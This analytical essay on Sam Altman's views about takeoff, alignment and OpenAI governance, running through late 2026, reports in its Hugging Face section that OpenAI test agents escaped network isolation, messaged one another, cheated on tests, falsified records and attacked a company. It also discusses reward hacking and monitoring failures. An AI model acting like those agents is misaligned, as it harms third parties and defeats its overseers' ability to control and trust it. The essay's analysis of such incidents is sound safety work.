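Altman became less calm in 2026. Early in the year he said that takeoff would be faster than he had originally thought. In an episode of The a16z Show released on 6 December, he agreed with people in San Francisco who think that "we are on the eve of the singularity", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the singularity is near*. He was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. He called himself a natural accelerationist but had regretfully concluded that developers would need common limits on how fast and how far self-improvement goes.

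A week earlier, he and Greg Brockman had proposed a different kind of limit in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They still thought it imperative to build smarter AI, but wanted "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would also have to show they had sufficient safeguards before going past each new level of capability. AI companies would agree on these limits among themselves, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

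OpenAI pointed to perplexity, a standard statistic for how well a language model predicts text, as a measure of progress. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's prediction of the next word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary with the same title as the essay, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This is a fair criticism of the word "evolving", since a limit that moves whenever the companies want would not restrain them. Requiring proof of safeguards could restrain them more, if someone other than the developer judged the proof.

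Altman had already raised the idea of limits in 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI suggested that leading developers might one day agree to slow the growth of the computing power they used for new models. Three months later Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed a cap on how much AI could improve each year, in a passage that Hadshar and Lintz also quote. But at that time Altman expected an early start to do much to keep takeoff slow. By the end of 2026 he was relying on an agreement instead, though by his own earlier reasoning one had become harder to get.

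OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was also torn. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in September he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common, but thought the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly was the need to build defences against AI, an argument Kahn found circular.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

A fast takeoff would most likely come from recursive self-improvement, so an early sign of one would be AI research speeding up because AI does more of it. OpenAI's September report describes how its research staff use AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. Before June, the agents ran for less time than people worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. OpenAI measured only how long the agents ran, but in Fortune, Kahn described the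 figure as three days of research output.

OpenAI also had an AI system judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, leaving out cases where the result was unclear. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning. Researchers were running more experiments per person than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had far more computing power, so the increase wasn't all due to AI.

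In a November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI estimated that agents working alone completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

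Weak spots like this can slow down everything else. Suppose AI makes half the work of developing a model ten times as fast but doesn't speed up the other half. The whole job then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, which makes it only about 1.8 times as fast. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottleneck, possibly along with computing power.

Google DeepMind looked more directly at results and in October 2026 reported no significant speed-up. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed the unusually high score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits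 AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). These claims could both be true if AI does a large share of the work behind each advance but advances are getting harder to find, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

AI progress has clearly accelerated once. The research group Epoch AI combines many test results into a single capability index. Since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, compared with 6 a year for models without reasoning. AI agents could do little research in 2024, so something else probably caused the acceleration.

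Progress in Anthropic's models sped up later, in late 2025, and some people credited coding agents. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts this in a comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI and Anthropic each roughly doubled their pace once, which could mean that Anthropic got large-scale reasoning training to work a year after OpenAI. If AI had caused a further speed-up, the frontier should have accelerated twice. The data are sparse and noisy, but Anthropic's later start with reasoning training seems the simpler explanation.

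METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, then works out the length of task that a model completes half the time. In 2025 it put this at about five minutes for GPT-4 and two hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, so the length doubled roughly every six months between them. In METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found that the abilities most useful for AI research were still improving fast but becoming harder to measure. One difficulty is that testing long tasks requires paying skilled people to spend days on them for comparison.

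Success on test tasks may also exaggerate what AI can do at work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's results with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times the length in OpenAI's data and 41 times the length in Google's. Naam attributes this to real work being much messier than a test. A constant gap would not show that progress is slower than the tests imply, because both lengths could be doubling equally fast. But Naam also found that the gap with OpenAI's data widened between June and October, which suggests that useful research ability is growing more slowly than the test results imply. However, four months is a short period, and researchers may have started giving agents harder work as the agents improved.

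By late 2026, AI was doing much more of the work of AI research, but there was little sign that this had made AI improve faster.

### When takeoff began

Whether this counts as a slow takeoff depends on the starting date. If takeoff began by June 2025, as Altman wrote at the time, it has lasted at least 18 months without producing superintelligence, which rules out a one-year takeoff. A slow takeoff would end between about 2030 and 2035.

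But if takeoff begins only with the first AGI, it has barely started. Altman expected OpenAI to have AGI internally by the end of 2026, so a one-year takeoff would last until the end of 2027, and nothing that has happened so far could rule it out.

Suppose superintelligence arrives in June 2028, three months after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher. If takeoff began in June 2025, it would have lasted three years, halfway between the one year Altman called fast and the five he was willing to call slow. If it began at the end of 2026, it would have lasted 18 months, much closer to the fast takeoff he told Fridman he was very afraid of.

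## Alignment hopes and fears

Altman told Fridman that nobody had yet "discovered a way to align a super powerful system". He said RLHF worked at the scale of GPT-4, but thought that even there it might mostly be a way to make models more useful. He also said people outside the field separate alignment from capability too sharply. In his view, better alignment techniques usually make models more capable and vice versa, with some important exceptions that he did not name.

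When Fridman brought up Yudkowsky's warning that AI will probably kill everyone, Altman said there was "some chance of that" but gave no number. He thought people would not work hard enough on the danger unless they acknowledged it, and he agreed the problem needed new techniques. But he said much of the founding work on AI safety dated from before people believed in deep learning, and its ideas had not changed enough since. The only way he knew to solve such a problem was "iterating our way through it", while limiting how often developers have only one chance to get things right.

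### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its practice of releasing gradually stronger systems *iterative deployment*. Altman wanted the company to make its mistakes "while the stakes are low". Outside users would find abilities and weaknesses that OpenAI could never have found by itself, and the company could then fix the faults or take a model offline. He also wanted governments and other institutions to have time to adapt, and said that even critics in AI safety saw some benefit in that.

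Karl von Wendt, a German writer who explains AI safety to the public, objected in *What can we learn from Lex Fridman's interview with Sam Altman?* (2023) that limiting the number of one-shot situations is not enough unless the number falls to zero. He assumed that a single failure could be fatal. If each one-shot situation has a 90% chance of going well, the chance that ten in a row go well is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Cutting the number to one raises the chance to 90% but still leaves a 10% chance of disaster.

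The best reply is that experience also improves the odds each time. If early releases teach developers enough to raise their chance of surviving each one-shot situation from 90% to 99%, they would have a 97% chance of surviving three, which is better than the 90% chance of surviving one unprepared. Working everything out in theory first would still leave at least one such situation, because the theory has to work the first time someone uses it on a superintelligence. Only never building a superintelligence would avoid them all, and von Wendt did welcome Altman's remark that OpenAI might never build AGI.

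This reply assumes that lessons from weak systems carry over to strong ones and that dangerous mistakes happen after release, when users can find them.

### The flattering chatbot

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users quickly noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to like agreement, so the new reward weakened the part of the training that had limited flattery.

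Users found the fault and OpenAI reversed it within days, which is roughly how Altman said iterative deployment should work. But some of OpenAI's expert testers had already said that the model felt slightly off, and the company released it anyway because its other tests looked good and a small trial suggested that users liked it. User feedback had also helped cause the fault, so learning from users does not automatically make a model safer.

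Not all mistakes of this kind were minor, either. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had validated his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility. Adam died two weeks before the update, so withdrawing it could not have helped him.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. Agents in the tests got around the controls blocking their internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release. OpenAI let outside investigators work at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’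 behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their finding that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. Many had tasks that were impossible by mistake, and they looked for ways to cheat. They worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that the scoring program would reject answers they had not earned. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check they were worried about, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

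This is a serious problem for Altman's argument. Iterative deployment can only catch faults in models that a company deploys, so no customer could have found this one. As models become more capable, they can do more harm while their developer is still training and testing them.

Altman could reply that releasing models had taught OpenAI how to prevent this, and that the company didn't apply the lesson to its own tests. OpenAI later found that the instructions and controls it used in ChatGPT could make the models over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same kind of test. It also had programs that monitored its models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI improved this monitoring after the attack, and estimated that the version in use by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late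 May, one team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how serious this was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's alarm went off.

The agents obtained some private data from Hugging Face, but did not affect OpenAI's customers. The stakes were low compared with what Yudkowsky fears. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and Altman called it the company's biggest single wake-up call, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). Yet in early September, in an interview for Allen's *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026), he said of AI development in general that "it has all gone quite well so far". That is fair if he meant the damage, but it is much too generous as a description of OpenAI's control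 over its models.

In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, the blogger thezvi (2026) found little self-reflection in OpenAI's technical report, especially about its decisions and safety culture. METR's report didn't address these either, since it covered the agents' behaviour and not how OpenAI had investigated or planned to respond. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from METR's report, although METR stands by its conclusions.

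### Can alignment improve faster than capability?

Altman told Fridman he cared that OpenAI's "degree of alignment increases faster than our rate of capability progress". Von Wendt thought this sounded like marketing and asked what a degree of alignment could be. His quotation leaves out the words "one thing that I care about is that", which makes Altman's goal look like a boast. His question is still a good one, because a goal is not much use if nobody can measure it.

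One possible measure is how often a model does something harmful that its users did not ask for. But even if that rate falls, expected harm can rise if capability grows quickly. Expected harm is the number of tasks, times the rate of misbehaviour, times the damage from each failure. Suppose a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one, but does ten times as many tasks and can do 100 times as much damage when it fails. Expected harm then grows 100-fold. To keep it constant, the rate of misbehaviour would have to fall by a factor of 1,000.

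Low rates of misbehaviour are also hard to establish. To be 95% confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one in 10,000 tasks, testers need about 30,000 tasks in a row without a failure, and those tasks have to resemble the model's real work. At Hugging Face, the same model could be over 100 times more or less dangerous depending on its instructions and controls, so a single score would mean little. The agents also influenced one another, which testing each agent alone would miss. One had doubts about running unauthorised code but went ahead after another agent told it to.

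The records may not be reliable either. METR found that agents falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it examined, to hide how they got their answers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. This count can't show whether alignment is improving, because it depends on how many agents are running and how hard people look.

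The incident also complicates Altman's claim that alignment and capability research are very close. This was largely true of RLHF, since people want a model that understands what they ask for. But in the training that produced reasoning models, a program rewards correct results, so an agent that cheats undetected gets the same reward as an honest one. OpenAI found that training had reinforced complicated forms of cheating, which became more common during a run that contributed to the model behind the attack, so training for better results made the model less aligned.

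OpenAI still describes safety and capability as being in a race, but its documents differ on whether safety must be ahead. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises that OpenAI's ability to align and secure its models "must stay ahead" of what they can do, while *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks only that safety "keeps pace".

### Disinformation, economic shocks and open models

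Altman told Fridman that his current worries were disinformation, economic shocks or something else on a scale far beyond what society was prepared for. He said these problems did not require a superintelligence or a machine "trying to deceive us".

On disinformation, Altman asked how anyone would know if language models were directing most of the conversation on Twitter, and answered that nobody would. A University of Zurich experiment supports him on a small scale. Over several months, researchers used AI accounts to post more than 1,700 comments in a Reddit debating forum, and users learned of it only when the researchers told the moderators in 2025. Models can also change minds. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that methods that made the models more persuasive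 also tended to make them less accurate. But the participants had agreed to talk to a chatbot about politics, which most voters never do. There is good evidence that AI can persuade people unnoticed, but much less that it has already transformed public opinion.

The economic shock has not arrived on the scale Altman feared. A 2025 study by the Budget Lab at Yale found no discernible disruption in the American labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT came out. The fall in employment among young programmers and the shrinking share of income going to employees in 2026 are warning signs, but they are far from a shock nobody could have prepared for.

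Altman was most confident about open models, which anyone can download and run. He called it a certainty that there would soon be many capable ones with "very few to no safety controls". He was right, though the forecast was easy because the weights of Meta's LLaMA model had leaked online a few weeks earlier. In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models in the comparison. OpenAI released open models of its own in August 2025, after testing whether someone could retrain them to be dangerous.

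The danger has grown with the models' abilities. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI warned that open models would soon be able to do similar things. Although a developer can change the rules for its own tests in a week, it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This also limits iterative deployment, because Altman's case for it relied on being able to correct a model after release.

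### Superalignment and the pressure to release

Altman said it was a very good time to "significantly ramp up technical alignment work". In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The company gave the team four years to solve the main technical problems of aligning a superintelligence and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had already secured.

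The team was working on a weakness of RLHF. Human raters can't reliably reward good answers once they no longer understand them. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), team members tested a small version of this problem, with a weak model in place of the human raters. They trained GPT-4 on labels, many of them wrong, from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. On language tasks GPT-4 did not simply copy the mistakes, and with the team's best method it performed at about the level of GPT-3.5. This was encouraging, but GPT-4 still fell short of its full ability, and the method worked much less well for training a model to judge ChatGPT's answers.

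In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team, less than a year into its four-year plan. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that the team never received the promised 20%. If Fortune's sources were right, OpenAI broke its promise. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. That can be a sensible way to organise safety research, but it does not explain the missing computing power.

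Altman's promise not to take shortcuts was vague. He told Fridman he was glad that OpenAI had spent months testing GPT-4 while people were demanding the model. Two years later, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving some testers only days to examine new models. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work faster, which is plausible for routine checks but less so for finding unfamiliar dangers.

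In April 2025 OpenAI also revised its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets out what it must do when a model becomes dangerous. OpenAI said it might now relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first check that the risks had changed, and it would announce the decision and remain more protective than the competitor. Even with those conditions, the revision is hard to reconcile with Altman telling Fridman that OpenAI would stick to its mission while others took shortcuts.

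### Profit and control

Altman told Fridman that OpenAI's structure was a reason to trust it under pressure. He said that the nonprofit was "fully in charge" and that the cap on profits left the company with no incentive to "capture unlimited value". He worried about companies that had that incentive. He also said that he had no control of the board and didn't want any.

The board tested this on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed him for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman returned within five days with a mostly new board. Helen Toner, who had voted to remove him as a director, later said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about safety. A law firm's review for the new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, and concluded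 that his conduct did not require his removal. Altman had described his formal powers to Fridman accurately, but the board couldn't enforce its decision against the staff and investors, so he had far more power than his description suggested.

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part after objections from civic groups and talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different version in October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of the commercial company. The foundation's safety committee can stop a release, and on safety matters the company's directors may consider only the mission. Critics point out that almost the same people sit on both boards, so the foundation is unlikely to overrule the company.

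The cap on profits is gone, and the foundation received about 26% of the shares instead of everything above the cap. Suppose investors and employees could take at most C under the old rules, and the business eventually produces a total value of V. Once V exceeded C, the foundation would have received V − C. It now receives 0.26V, so it loses from the change if V is more than about 1.35 times C. This calculation leaves out future dilution and a right to extra shares if the price rises more than tenfold, and OpenAI has not published C. But the foundation is better off if OpenAI does only fairly well, and worse off if AGI makes almost unlimited amounts of money, which is the case the cap existed for.

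Altman said in May 2025 that the cap on investors' returns had made sense when one company might dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. Yet in 2023, just before praising the cap, he had told Fridman that there would be "many AGIs in the world". A more convincing explanation for dropping the cap is that OpenAI needed huge investments and investors did not want their returns limited.

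### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 fits Altman's promises better. On 7 August the company slowed work on Astra, saying it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards for a model at that level during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

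On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold. It had moved risky work into more isolated systems and extended its monitoring, which uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Staff must pause the work if the monitors raise the most serious kind of alarm, unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is false. According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, though the company said its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident.

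A research model soon gained limited access to the internet despite the new isolation, and OpenAI again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out rules for research, internal use and release. Training now takes place offline, and the job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reports in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that staff can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds.

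Critics doubt that pauses like these change much. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that AI companies had settled on the milder word "pacing" and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. OpenAI released Astra within a month of first slowing work on it. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the race to superintelligence, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that people would need "more than a unilateral temporary pause" to stay in charge. He wants governments to stop companies from creating superhuman autonomous systems.

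The pauses still delayed OpenAI and cost it money while its competitors kept working, so they are evidence that Altman meant some of what he told Fridman. In September he made a stricter promise, telling Fortune that OpenAI should not train or release a model without a credible safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that people can control it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published two weeks later, treats full safety cases as a goal, because nobody can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aircraft. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leaders can also reject their safety advisers' recommendations, subject to oversight by a board committee.
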